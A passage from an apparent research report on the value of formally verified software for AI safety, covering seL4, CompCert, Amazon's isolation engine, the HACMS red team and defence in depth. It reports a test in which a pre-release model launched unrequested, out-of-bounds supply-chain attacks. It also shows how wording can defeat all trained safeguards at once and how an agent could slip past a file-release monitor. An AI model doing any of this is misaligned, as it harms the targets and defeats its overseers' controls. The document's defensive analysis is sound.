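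On this record, people with very large aims produced much of the theory, and people with narrow aims made it useful, usually by giving up the large one. Intel is partly an exception, because a $475 million mistake was enough to make it pay for proofs without any grand programme. If guarantees never reach general AI, the remaining value of provable AI safety research would depend on somebody narrowing its aims in the same way. A team that works towards guarantees for general AI until the money runs out may leave papers that nobody finds a use for in another twenty years. It has a much better chance of leaving a tool if it spends part of its grant on one narrow job with a waiting user.

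A sceptical funder could go further and fund only the narrow job. Judging by this record, that would probably be the better choice for anyone who wants results within ten years, but the work would rely on theory that someone else had funded.

### Long lags and fast AI

If the past lags still held, theory funded in 2026 would reach its users between 2038 and 2065. That is a serious problem if dangerous AI systems arrive much sooner. Work on the last missing piece of a tool would reach users sooner, in the early 2030s by most of the lags in the table.

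AI could speed up the writing of proofs, code and specifications in this process. Specifications were a bottleneck at Microsoft, where a senior manager once said that it took a PhD to develop the rules for drivers. Better guidelines later let interns and ordinary engineers do this work, and they wrote or revised 150 of the roughly 210 rules in the 2009 version. A language model might now draft such rules in an afternoon, but someone would still have to check that they specified the right behaviour.

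But much of the delay had other causes. Even if an AI finds proofs quickly, people still have to be persuaded to use them. A costly bug convinced Intel's managers, and Facebook's team had to find out when developers were willing to read a warning.

The evidence from 2026 is suggestive at best. Amazon uses cvc5 in a service that checks text against an organisation's policies, and has begun using it to analyse specifications and generate tests in Kiro, a programming environment built around AI agents. These products show that AI has created new uses for mature solvers, but they don't measure how quickly a new theory now becomes a tool. A few years of AI-assisted research is also too short to show whether lags of ten or twenty years have shrunk.

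In 2016 Facebook's Infer team began work on a tool to prove that programs were free of data races, errors in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. Ten months later, engineers who were about to restructure the Android app asked for help. The proof tool was still a year from launch, so the team built a faster bug-finder instead and, in its own words, "gave up on the ideal of proving absolute race freedom". Developers made over 2,500 fixes with it in the year to March 2018. This was a good decision for an app, where a missed race might cause a crash. A team under the same pressure to contain a dangerous AI might make the same choice and end up with a useful tool, but without the guarantee that had justified the research.

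## Verified kernels, compilers and runtimes inside AI infrastructure

Facebook's Infer team gave up on a proof to ship a tool in time. Other teams finished theirs, including those behind the seL4 kernel and the CompCert C compiler, the usual examples of what formal verification can do. Neither team was thinking about AI, but AI companies' servers also run kernels and compiled code.

A proof about a kernel, compiler or runtime gives no information about the AI model running on top of it. The component therefore helps AI safety only if it separates something dangerous from something worth protecting.

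### Where a verified part could go

The table shows the main places in a system that trains or runs AI models. GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and a thief would need them to copy the model.

| Part | Its job | What a proof could establish | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Confines code that an AI agent writes or runs | The code can reach only the files and connections on a list | Someone puts too much on the list |
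| Hypervisor | Lets several virtual machines share one computer | No virtual machine can read or change another's memory | Secrets leak through timing |
| Weight storage | Holds the model's weights | Only requests with a valid key succeed | A thief gets hold of a valid key |
| Network gateway | Controls what leaves the data centre | No more than a set amount of data leaves each day | There is another way out |
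| Cryptography | Encrypts weights and messages | The code computes the right function | Someone mishandles the keys |
| Accelerator firmware | Starts and manages the GPU | The chip loads only approved code | The chip is faulty |

The gateway may be the easiest of these to specify. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the gateway lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled every computer behind the gateway would still need 100 days to send the weights through it. The code mainly has to count bytes, so the proof could be fairly small, but it wouldn't cover a forgotten network cable that bypassed the gateway.

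### seL4

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that device drivers and other services run as ordinary programs and the privileged part stays small, at 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

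They described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each operation does, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. They then proved that each level behaves only in ways that the level above allows:

$$\text{behaviours}(\text{C code}) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(\text{executable}) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(\text{abstract})$$

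Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel can never crash or get stuck in an endless loop, even if the programs running on it are buggy or malicious. The proof would therefore cover a program written by a hostile AI, much as the water tank's shield works with any learner.

Most of the effort went into invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150, which required showing that every kernel operation preserved each one.

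The proof, including its libraries, came to 200,000 lines, about 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, 11 on the kernel itself and 9 on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Other published figures differ because they cover different work. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives about 25 person-years including design and documentation. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4, gives 12 person-years and an estimated $350 per line of code, or about $3 million for the kernel.

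Verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects, many of them simple typing mistakes that could crash the kernel or open a security hole. Earlier use had uncovered 16. Those came from student projects and from adapting the kernel to another processor, not from a systematic search, so the two counts aren't a fair comparison of proof and testing.

The proof doesn't seem to have made seL4 slow. Passing a message between programs took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for hand-written assembly code in a comparable kernel. (The fast version of the code was not yet part of the proof in 2009.)

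The team has since extended the proofs to security properties and, on some processors, to the compiled program, which removes the need to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to trust, including the hardware, a few hundred lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The US military research programme HACMS put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has built it into the operating system for its cars.

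### CompCert and the random programs

A proof about C code is worth little if the compiler then translates the code wrongly. CompCert's developers dealt with this by verifying the compiler. The theorem in CompCert's manual covers every source program S that the compiler turns into machine code T without reporting an error:

$$\text{compile}(S) = T \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, b \in \text{allowed}(S):\ \text{behaviour}(T)\ \text{matches or improves on}\ b$$

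Here allowed(S) is the set of behaviours that the C language permits for S. Behaviour means input, output and whether the program stops, but not how long it takes or how much memory it uses. The compiler works in 15 passes, and the developers proved each one correct separately, then combined the proofs. About 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms are now verified. The exceptions include some early simplifications and the final assembly.

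Researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. They built Csmith, which writes random but valid C programs, and compiled each program with several compilers. If one compiler's version printed a different answer from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

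Csmith found bugs in CompCert too. One version got the test −1 ≤ (1 && x) wrong. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the test should always be true, but the compiled code always evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which nobody had verified at the time. Another problem came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

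CompCert's developers responded by verifying more of the front end. Csmith then ran for about six years of processor time without finding a program that the 2011 development version compiled wrongly. All the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages, where most optimisation happens, but CompCert had none there.

This was strong evidence for proof in 2011, but ordinary compilers have improved since. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.1 and found no bugs, but he found none in GCC or LLVM's C compiler either. The GCC and LLVM developers had spent years fixing the bugs Csmith found, so a clean result from the same tool doesn't prove that few bugs are left. Still, a funder who wants to know what CompCert adds should compare it with today's GCC, which random testing has made much better at far lower cost than a proof.

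Code compiled with CompCert runs about 10 per cent slower than code compiled with GCC at its first level of optimisation, and the gap is wider for programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic. Training a model is mostly matrix arithmetic, usually on GPUs, for which CompCert doesn't produce code. It suits small programs whose failure could kill someone. In March 2026 CompCert passed qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, after what its developers called a huge effort. AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler, also lists a certification project in nuclear power on its page *Formally verified compilation*.

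### CakeML, HACL* and Amazon's isolation engine

CakeML is a verified compiler and runtime for a language in the ML family. Its proof extends to machine code and includes the garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs. Its developers also ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, so the theorem covers the compiler's own machine code. Researchers have used CakeML to build Candle, a proof checker verified down to machine code. Candle therefore does not rely on an unverified runtime, unlike a program proved correct in Lean whose runtime turned out to have a memory error. Few companies write software in ML, so CakeML is probably most useful for small trusted tools like Candle.

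HACL* is a library of cryptographic code that its developers verify in a specialised language and then translate into C. They prove that the code has no memory errors and computes the right function. They also prove that secret keys don't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the code uses, which closes a common timing leak. Firefox has used parts of the library since 2017, and Python now includes its hash functions. Adoption was fairly easy because the result is ordinary C that runs about as fast as good unverified code, and programmers can use it without knowing anything about proofs.

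Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is closer to AI infrastructure because it already runs in a large commercial cloud. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that Amazon's existing hypervisor was complex and hadn't been designed for verification. Engineers therefore moved the code that keeps virtual machines apart into a small new component, written in a subset of Rust. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines start and when they run, but any operation that touches a customer's data must go through the engine.

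The confidentiality proof uses a property called noninterference. If an observer can't tell two states of the system apart before a step, the observer still can't tell them apart afterwards:

$$s \sim t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{step}(s) \sim \text{step}(t)$$

A program that set a public value to 1 whenever a private value was 1 would break this rule, because anyone reading the public value would learn the private one. (The real theorem makes exceptions for information that the system is supposed to release.)

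Amazon made the engine generally available in June 2026 on all machines with its Graviton5 processor, and customers can't switch it off. Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs depend on the Rust compiler and the hardware being correct. The proofs cover the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proofs, list PCI device management among the parts still to do. Servers usually connect GPUs through PCI, so a version for AI training would need this part. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, better suited to running an agent's tools than to training a large model.

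Customers have reported big speed gains on the new machines, such as 36 per cent for the database company ClickHouse (InfoQ, 2026). But that figure compares a new chip with an older one, so it could hide a slowdown caused by the isolation engine.

Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, names seL4 among the projects that inspired Amazon's team. The announcement came sixteen years after the seL4 proof, in line with the long lags for earlier theory. Amazon paid for the product itself, so a philanthropist who funded a similar one for another large cloud company would probably make little difference to whether it got built. The case for funding the seL4 research looks much stronger, because no cloud company was paying for it in 2009.

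### Bugs around the edges

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that came with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network, so bugs are easy to introduce and hard to reproduce. The team found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks.

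Eleven of the sixteen bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. One server crashed because its code treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, when a read may return only part of it. Another server accepted duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Two more bugs were in specifications, including one that did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The remaining three were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program.

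The team spent more than eight months looking and found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although mature unverified systems have many such bugs. The 16 bugs it did find were concentrated in a few hundred lines of interface code and specification for each system, and a testing tool that the team wrote for those parts could detect 13 of them. The sample is small and the systems were prototypes, but CompCert's bugs followed the same pattern. A funder paying for a proof should probably also pay for tests of the interface code and specification.

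### What the proofs leave out

Running AI on a verified kernel such as seL4 is difficult because GPUs write directly to memory. The seL4 proof assumes that only the processor does this, or that any other device that does so behaves properly. Either someone has to verify the GPU driver, or separate hardware has to confine the GPU to its own region of memory, and then people have to trust that hardware and its settings. AMD's open-source Linux driver has more than five million lines, many of them generated automatically, compared with 8,700 for seL4.

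Timing can also give secrets away. Two programs on one chip share parts such as caches, so one can learn about the other from how quickly its own requests finish. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover such leaks. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) consider ordinary process isolation too weak to protect secrets from malicious code on the same machine. In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, they prove that programs can be isolated in time as well, but only with hardware built to support it.

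Another strong assumption at the scale of AI training is that the hardware works. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, and attributed more than half of them to GPU problems. Most such faults stop a job without helping an attacker, but a proof about software can't rule out the few that silently change a result.

In 2018 Simon Biggs, Damon Lee and Gernot Heiser examined critical security flaws in Linux and judged that an operating system built on a verified microkernel would have eliminated 40 per cent of them and made nearly all the rest less than critical. Heiser helped create seL4, a verified microkernel, and some of the benefit comes from splitting the system into small parts, which doesn't require a proof. Even so, the study suggests that a verified kernel could stop a good share of attacks that exploit operating system flaws.

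A verified kernel wouldn't stop a thief with a stolen password, or an AI agent using access that somebody gave it by mistake. Several 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached real systems were attributed to misconfigured test environments, which a correct kernel alone does not fix.

### What verified systems code costs now

The effort needed for a proof tends to rise faster than the size of the system. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports that in seL4 effort grew in proportion to the length of a proof, which grew with the square of the size of the statement proved. If the same holds for whole systems, splitting one large specification into ten equal, independent parts would cut the work by nine-tenths, because each part would need a hundredth of the effort. Real parts interact, so the saving would be smaller, but it is still a good reason to fund small components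 with simple interfaces, as Amazon did.

The effort needed to maintain a proof varies even more. When the seL4 team added an operation that combined existing ones, updating the proof took less than a person-week. Adding interrupts and a new way of organising memory took one and a half to two person-years. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites the addition of a single-use permission to reply to a message, which needed about a person-year of new proof because it broke existing invariants. AI developers change their software constantly, and few would wait a year for an updated proof.

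Language models are starting to change these figures. In December 2025 Chenyuan Yang and colleagues reported testing AI agents on 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, and the best agent completed more than 80 per cent. Several companies now sell AI proof tools. If AI could do nine-tenths of the proof work specific to seL4, the human effort would fall from 11 person-years to about one, less than the 2.2 the team spent designing and writing the kernel.

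That may be too optimistic for a new system. The tasks in the test came from projects where people had already designed the code for proof and written the specifications. In seL4, 80 per cent of the effort in the first and larger stage of the proof went into invariants, and an AI working on a new kernel would have to find these as well as prove them. Amazon's proofs grew from 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 by the 2026 release, so large proofs can grow quickly, but line counts don't measure how much labour AI saved.

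For now, a cautious budget would assume that AI makes proofs much cheaper to write and to repair, and that specifications, interfaces and the search for a user cost about what they did before. Before paying for a new verified component, a funder could ask the applicants for five things:

1. The property they will prove, in words a buyer would understand. "No virtual machine can read another's memory" is a property, and "the code is verified" isn't.
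2. The assumptions behind the proof, with the name of whoever will check each one. For AI systems the list should mention GPUs, timing and configuration.
3. The share of the attack surface (all the places where an attacker could try to get in or take something out) that the component covers. For a network gateway, this means counting the routes out of the building that don't pass through it.
4. The cost of repairing the proof after a small change and after a large one, and who will pay once the grant ends.
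5. A named organisation that has agreed to run the component, and the date by which it needs it.

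## Hardening critical infrastructure and adding independent layers of defence

Verified components can also protect systems that contain no AI from attacks by an AI or someone using one. Power, water, transport and communications networks depend on industrial controllers, small computers that open valves, switch circuits and change signals. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), many connections in such networks that once used dedicated wires now use the internet, where far more people can reach them.

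Attackers are also getting more help from AI. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that results on its cyber tasks were ahead of the trend since 2024. It also estimated that the length of software tasks leading models can complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the tasks would be about fifty times as long after two years, and a utility can easily take longer than that to replace its controllers.

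In September 2026 the institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested in simulation with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack and its targets were out of bounds, so the results reflect the models' inclinations as well as their abilities.

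### HACMS and its red team

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from remote attack. Security Affairs gives an estimated cost of $60 million for the whole programme, and Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* gives $18 million for the work on aircraft.

The air team had a hobbyist's quadcopter for research and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. The ground team had an army research robot and a self-driving heavy equipment transporter.

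A red team of professional hackers first attacked the unmodified vehicles. Aviation Today (2016) reports that those attacking the air vehicles came from the research firm Draper and the security firm AIS. They had six weeks, the documentation and all the source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the hackers found serious flaws in every vehicle. They could take over the quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and then posing as the operator. They compromised Little Bird in less than an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues).

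The air team then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, much of it in Ivory, a new language that rules out memory errors. After 16 months it had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proofs of three properties:

- The software has no memory errors.
- The quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or comes from someone without the right credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller.

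The red team got another six weeks and failed to break in. Attacks that targeted the hardware or required touching the aircraft were out of scope.

For a harder test, the researchers put the seL4 kernel on each aircraft's mission computer, which communicates with the ground, and divided the computer into two partitions. One held the critical code, and the other ran Linux and the camera software, both unverified. They then gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux partition. In one test, while the quadcopter was flying, the attackers destroyed its camera software from inside that partition but could not break out or affect the flight.

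In the last phase, the team added a verified geofence, which overrides any command that would take the aircraft outside a set area. Little Bird withstood attacks from an infected maintenance device plugged into its USB socket and from a camera that came with malicious software.

Much of Little Bird remained unverified. Its flight computer ran a commercial operating system, VxWorks, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because the mission computer separated it from the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. Nobody tried to guarantee that messages would get through jamming. The aircraft had to obey any authorised user, even one who ordered it to crash, so the team had no straightforward defence against an attacker who took over an authorised user's identity.

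In its final report, the red team said it had found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components. It described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA later took the quadcopter to the 2021 DEF CON hacker convention. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that hackers hijacked an ordinary version through its camera but failed against the verified one.

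This is good evidence that the rebuilt aircraft were much harder to attack, but weaker evidence about what the proofs contributed. The researchers also added authentication to a quadcopter that had no security, split up its software and rewrote much of it in Ivory, a memory-safe language. The red team never tested a version with those improvements but no proofs. An engineer today could get many of Ivory's benefits by using Rust, which is similar. The partition test is the best evidence for proof, because the kernel had to resist hostile code that was already running on it. Even there, a good unverified kernel might have withstood six weeks of attack.

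### What came after

According to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the results led to a clause in a US defence act that told the Defense Department to study such tools. DARPA funded two follow-on programmes, and the same company, now Collins Aerospace, led teams in both. The first, CASE, aimed to design resilience into systems from the start. The seL4 Foundation says CASE produced a framework for starting up and configuring seL4 systems in a verified way. The second, PROVERS, aims to make the tools usable by ordinary engineers. BAE Systems (2024) announced a $6 million contract for its part of the programme alone.

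*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reported in September 2025 that the Collins team had run existing drone software, unmodified, inside a virtual machine on seL4. The drones flew a surveillance mission in a simulation connected to real computing hardware. Two applications had to run in ordinary simulation because they didn't fit on a single processor core and seL4's support for several cores was unfinished. The team had not yet added the firewall or the monitor for odd behaviour.

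PROVERS researchers have also tried using AI to write specifications. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, started from English requirements for an isolette, an incubator for newborn babies. An OpenAI coding model worked for 33 minutes without completing any of the specification tasks. Once the researchers gave a newer version reusable rules for translating requirements, it completed the benchmark's tasks, including more than 40 formal contracts that the software then had to satisfy. This is encouraging, but the isolette is one small, well-documented example. In July 2026 Darren Cofer, who leads the Collins work, told a workshop that defence and aerospace companies still faced barriers to adoption, according to CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*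 (2026).

Some other tools are further along. A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data, and attackers often get in by sending it malformed files. DARPA says that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US National Archives already use tools from its programmes for generating secure parsers and patching old software. It is also running pilots with NASA and each of the military services, including one on the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone. Executive Gov reports that each pilot runs for two years.

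A related scheme pays for 18-month projects in which a red team attacks a system before and after engineers apply the tools. HigherGov lists cost-effectiveness among the things each project must document, which would fill a large gap in the evidence. But a before-and-after test has the same weakness as HACMS: if engineers tidy up the software while verifying it, nobody will know how much of any improvement came from the tidying. A funder could fix this fairly cheaply by paying for a third version, with the same changes but no proofs, and having the same red team attack it.

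Nine years after HACMS ended, its successors have produced some tools in daily use and many pilot projects. Most of the work is for the military and NASA. Water companies have older equipment, less money and fewer engineers, so the tools would probably take longer to reach them without outside help.

### Other ways to spend the same money

**Memory-safe languages** are the most direct alternative to proofs, because memory errors cause a large share of serious software flaws. Google reported in 2024 that these errors had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent, mainly because it wrote new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of the old code. This approach requires retraining programmers but no proof experts. The HACMS air project cost $225 per line for the quadcopter's 80,000 lines of code, although the money also paid for tools and the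 work on Little Bird. But proofs can rule out programming mistakes that memory safety doesn't prevent, such as a controller accepting a command from an unauthorised sender or opening the wrong valve.

**AI-assisted bug finding and patching** has become cheap. At the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, competing AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Nobody knows how many unplanted flaws such tools miss, so an operator can't assume a program is safe just because the tool stops finding flaws.

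**Isolation** limits the damage when something else fails, and it often needs no proof. For example, a data diode physically lets data travel in only one direction, so a power station can use one to send readings to head office while accepting nothing back. If the station also needs to receive commands, a data diode isn't enough, and a small verified gateway becomes much more attractive.

**Faster updates** deal with flaws that already have a patch. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the known vulnerabilities it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. Embedded systems are harder to update, and Cofer and colleagues point out that certification rules can make it difficult to patch them at all. This favours proof for controllers that will run for decades with few changes.

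AI may also be about to make proofs much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the formal methods company Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the proofs at 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that constantly tests open-source code with random inputs, yet Claude found bugs that had escaped notice for years. Like the bugs that Static Driver Verifier found after Microsoft's other tools had been used, these are better evidence of what proof adds than a raw count.

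Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the result, and security properties are a narrower target than complete correctness. Still, a philanthropist who funds handwritten proofs of this kind for ordinary libraries is now probably paying for work an AI company would do anyway. There is a stronger case for funding specifications of industrial controllers, which have few users and little promotional value to an AI company.

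### Bugs, passwords and proofs

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that proof is far better than AI bug finding because attackers can use a bug finder as well as defenders can. A defender has to find and fix every serious flaw and then get customers to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody missed. If a proof shows that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, a better bug finder won't help an attacker find one of that kind. Ammann thinks verified software could plausibly let defenders leave the "cat-and-mouse game entirely".

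The argument has force, but it exaggerates the difference between bug finders and proof tools. Defenders can run a bug finder before they release a program, when attackers usually can't see it. Attackers can also use proof tools, because a failed attempt to prove a program safe often points to the reason it isn't. Claude found bugs this way while writing its proofs. Attackers can't use the finished proof, so the advantage Ammann describes applies only to software that somebody has verified and installed. As long as most infrastructure runs on unverified code, better proof tools may help both sides.

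A more serious objection is that most attackers don't need a new bug. Excluding those caused by staff misuse or errors, 22 per cent of breaches in Verizon's 2025 figures began with stolen or guessed credentials, 20 per cent with a software vulnerability and 16 per cent with phishing (tricking someone by email or message). In the cases the security company Mandiant investigated, vulnerabilities accounted for 33 per cent and stolen credentials for 16 per cent, according to its *M-Trends 2025* report. Both reports mostly cover 2024, and the share that begins with software flaws may well have risen since, as AI made flaws easier to find.

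On Verizon's figures, flawless software would prevent at most a fifth of these breaches, and fewer if attackers switched to stolen passwords. Some of the preventable breaches exploit old flaws that already have a patch, and prompt updating would stop them more cheaply. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) estimates that roughly 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a standard public catalogue involve parsers. If parsers account for the same share of the flaws that attackers exploit, perfect parsers would prevent at most 16 per cent of breaches.

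DARPA's main example of the threat has the same problem. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, has gained access to American telecommunications and utility networks. According to the FBI director, cited in a footnote, the group uses tools already on its victims' networks, which defenders expect to see in use. Verified software might have kept the group out if it got in through a bug, but would do little about an intruder who looks like a member of staff.

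However, breach counts give the same weight to a stolen customer list and a regional blackout. An attacker who wants to black out a region may be willing to spend months looking for a flaw, so software flaws could matter more for infrastructure than these shares suggest.

Proofs can also help against stolen passwords if the specification limits what authorised users can do. Little Bird had to obey its operator because a military commander might have a good reason to destroy it, but a water company has no good reason to let anyone remotely set a dangerous dose of chlorine. It could put a verified limiter in front of the dosing pump that rejects any dose above a safe maximum, whoever requests it. This limiter would be similar to the shield on the water tank and the geofence on Little Bird. An intruder with the manager's password could still do damage by turning the chlorine off, unless the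 limiter also enforced a minimum dose.

### Three layers and a common cause

Operators normally use several of these measures at once, so that an attack does harm only if all of them fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. The chance that every layer fails depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make the others more likely.

Suppose an AI company uses three trained safeguards to stop people from using its model to attack a power grid. It trains the model to refuse and has two other models screen the requests and the answers. Each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

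Now add a 2 per cent chance of a common cause, such as a way of wording requests that fools all three. If c is the chance of the common cause and the p's are the chances that each layer fails without it, the chance of total failure is

$$c + (1-c)\,p_1 p_2 p_3 = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

Total failure is now about 21 times as likely. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only lower the probability from 2.10 to 2.01 per cent, and adding more could never bring it below 2 per cent. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to about 1.1 per cent.

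A proved layer can therefore be valuable even if it is no more reliable than the safeguard it replaces. Suppose the grid operator replaces the third safeguard with a verified gateway that accepts only a short list of commands. Like the old safeguard, the gateway fails 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because someone has misconfigured it, but clever wording has no effect on it. The two remaining trained safeguards both fail with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3 per cent. Multiplying by the gateway's 10 per cent gives a 0.3 per cent chance that all three fail, a seventh of the previous figure.

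Average failure rates can also hide a common cause of failure. If one attacker in ten is skilled enough to beat any trained safeguard and the other nine can't beat even one, each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time, and so do all three together. A proof doesn't get weaker as attackers get more skilled, provided its assumptions hold. But skilled attackers will look for ways to break those assumptions, so the gateway's failure rate would also rise somewhat.

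Whether a proved layer really is independent depends on how people install and run it. The gateway in the example would share a cause of failure with the trained safeguards if:

- one administrator's password could switch off all of them;
- they ran on the same machine, and an attacker took control of it;
- the gateway relied on one of the trained models to label commands as safe;
- the same AI model wrote the gateway's specification and screened the requests, and made the same mistake in both.

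Two proved layers can also fail from the same cause. On Little Bird, seL4 kept the camera software in its partition and also protected the geofence from tampering, so a flaw in the kernel or the processor could have defeated both protections. A water company could avoid this by running its chlorine limiter on a separate computer with no network connection, so that an engineer would have to visit it to change the limits.

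## Using formal specifications without proofs

The limiter on the chlorine pump would do much of its job even if nobody proved its code correct, because an engineer would still have to choose a maximum dose and write it down. Even without a proof, people can use a precise specification to generate tests, judge whether a program passed them, monitor a running system for violations, and discover that they disagree about what they want.

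### A rule about sending files

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its files and email. The agent may send a file outside the company only after someone has approved that file for release.

To write this in the temporal logic of the water tank example, we need one more symbol, O, which means "now or at some earlier step". With one event per step, the rule is

$$\forall d\;\; G\big(\text{send}(d) \rightarrow O\,\text{approve}(d)\big)$$

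For every file d, whenever the agent sends d, someone must already have approved d. A monitor can enforce this with a list of approved files:

```
start:          the list is empty
approve(file):  add the file to the list
send(file):     allow it if the file is on the list, otherwise block it
```

The table shows some tests for the monitor, where A and B are files. The second version of the rule is explained below.

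| Events, in order | First version | Second version | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve A, send A | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| send A, approve A | Block | Block | Block |
| approve A, send B | Block | Block | Block |
| approve A, edit A, send A | Allow | Block | Block |
| approve A, edit A, approve A, send A | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The first version gets the fourth test wrong. An agent could get approval for a sales report, paste the customer database into it and send it. To prevent this, the second version uses S, for "since", and requires that nobody has edited the file since its last approval:

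$$\forall d\;\; G\big(\text{send}(d) \rightarrow (\lnot\,\text{edit}(d)\;\, S\;\, \text{approve}(d))\big)$$

The monitor needs one more line, which takes a file off the list when anyone edits that file. Even then, the agent could paste the database into the body of an email, which the monitor wouldn't count as sending a file. The rule is also useless if the agent can approve files itself.

### Random tests with known answers

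A computer can generate thousands of random sequences of approvals, edits and sends, and the formula gives the right answer for each one. The generator should choose from only two or three file names, because with a million it would almost never approve and send the same file.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon tests Cedar, its open-source language for rules about who may do what in an application. The team wrote a simple model of Cedar in 1,673 lines of Lean and a fast version for customers in 15,693 lines of Rust. They proved theorems about the model but not about the Rust code, because they considered the tools for verifying Rust too limited. Instead, they run both versions on millions of random inputs every day and compare the answers.

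This comparison had found 10 bugs by 2024. The team found another 11 by testing general properties of the Rust code, for example that printing a policy and reading it back in gives the same policy. Cedar's developers were still adjusting their random tests in 2026, according to changes cited in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026).

When the two versions disagree, either could be wrong. In one case, the model wrongly rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of text differently. The word "café", for example, has four characters but usually takes up five bytes. The team decided to drop the length feature because it would confuse users.

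Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed, because the tests didn't cover the relevant part of the program or never produced an input that triggered the bug. One of these bugs could make Cedar's policy checker run forever. The team found it only when they tried to prove that the checker always finishes, and their work on proofs uncovered three more. Testing against a specification therefore gave Amazon much of the benefit of formal methods, but not all.

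### Mistakes and disagreements in a design

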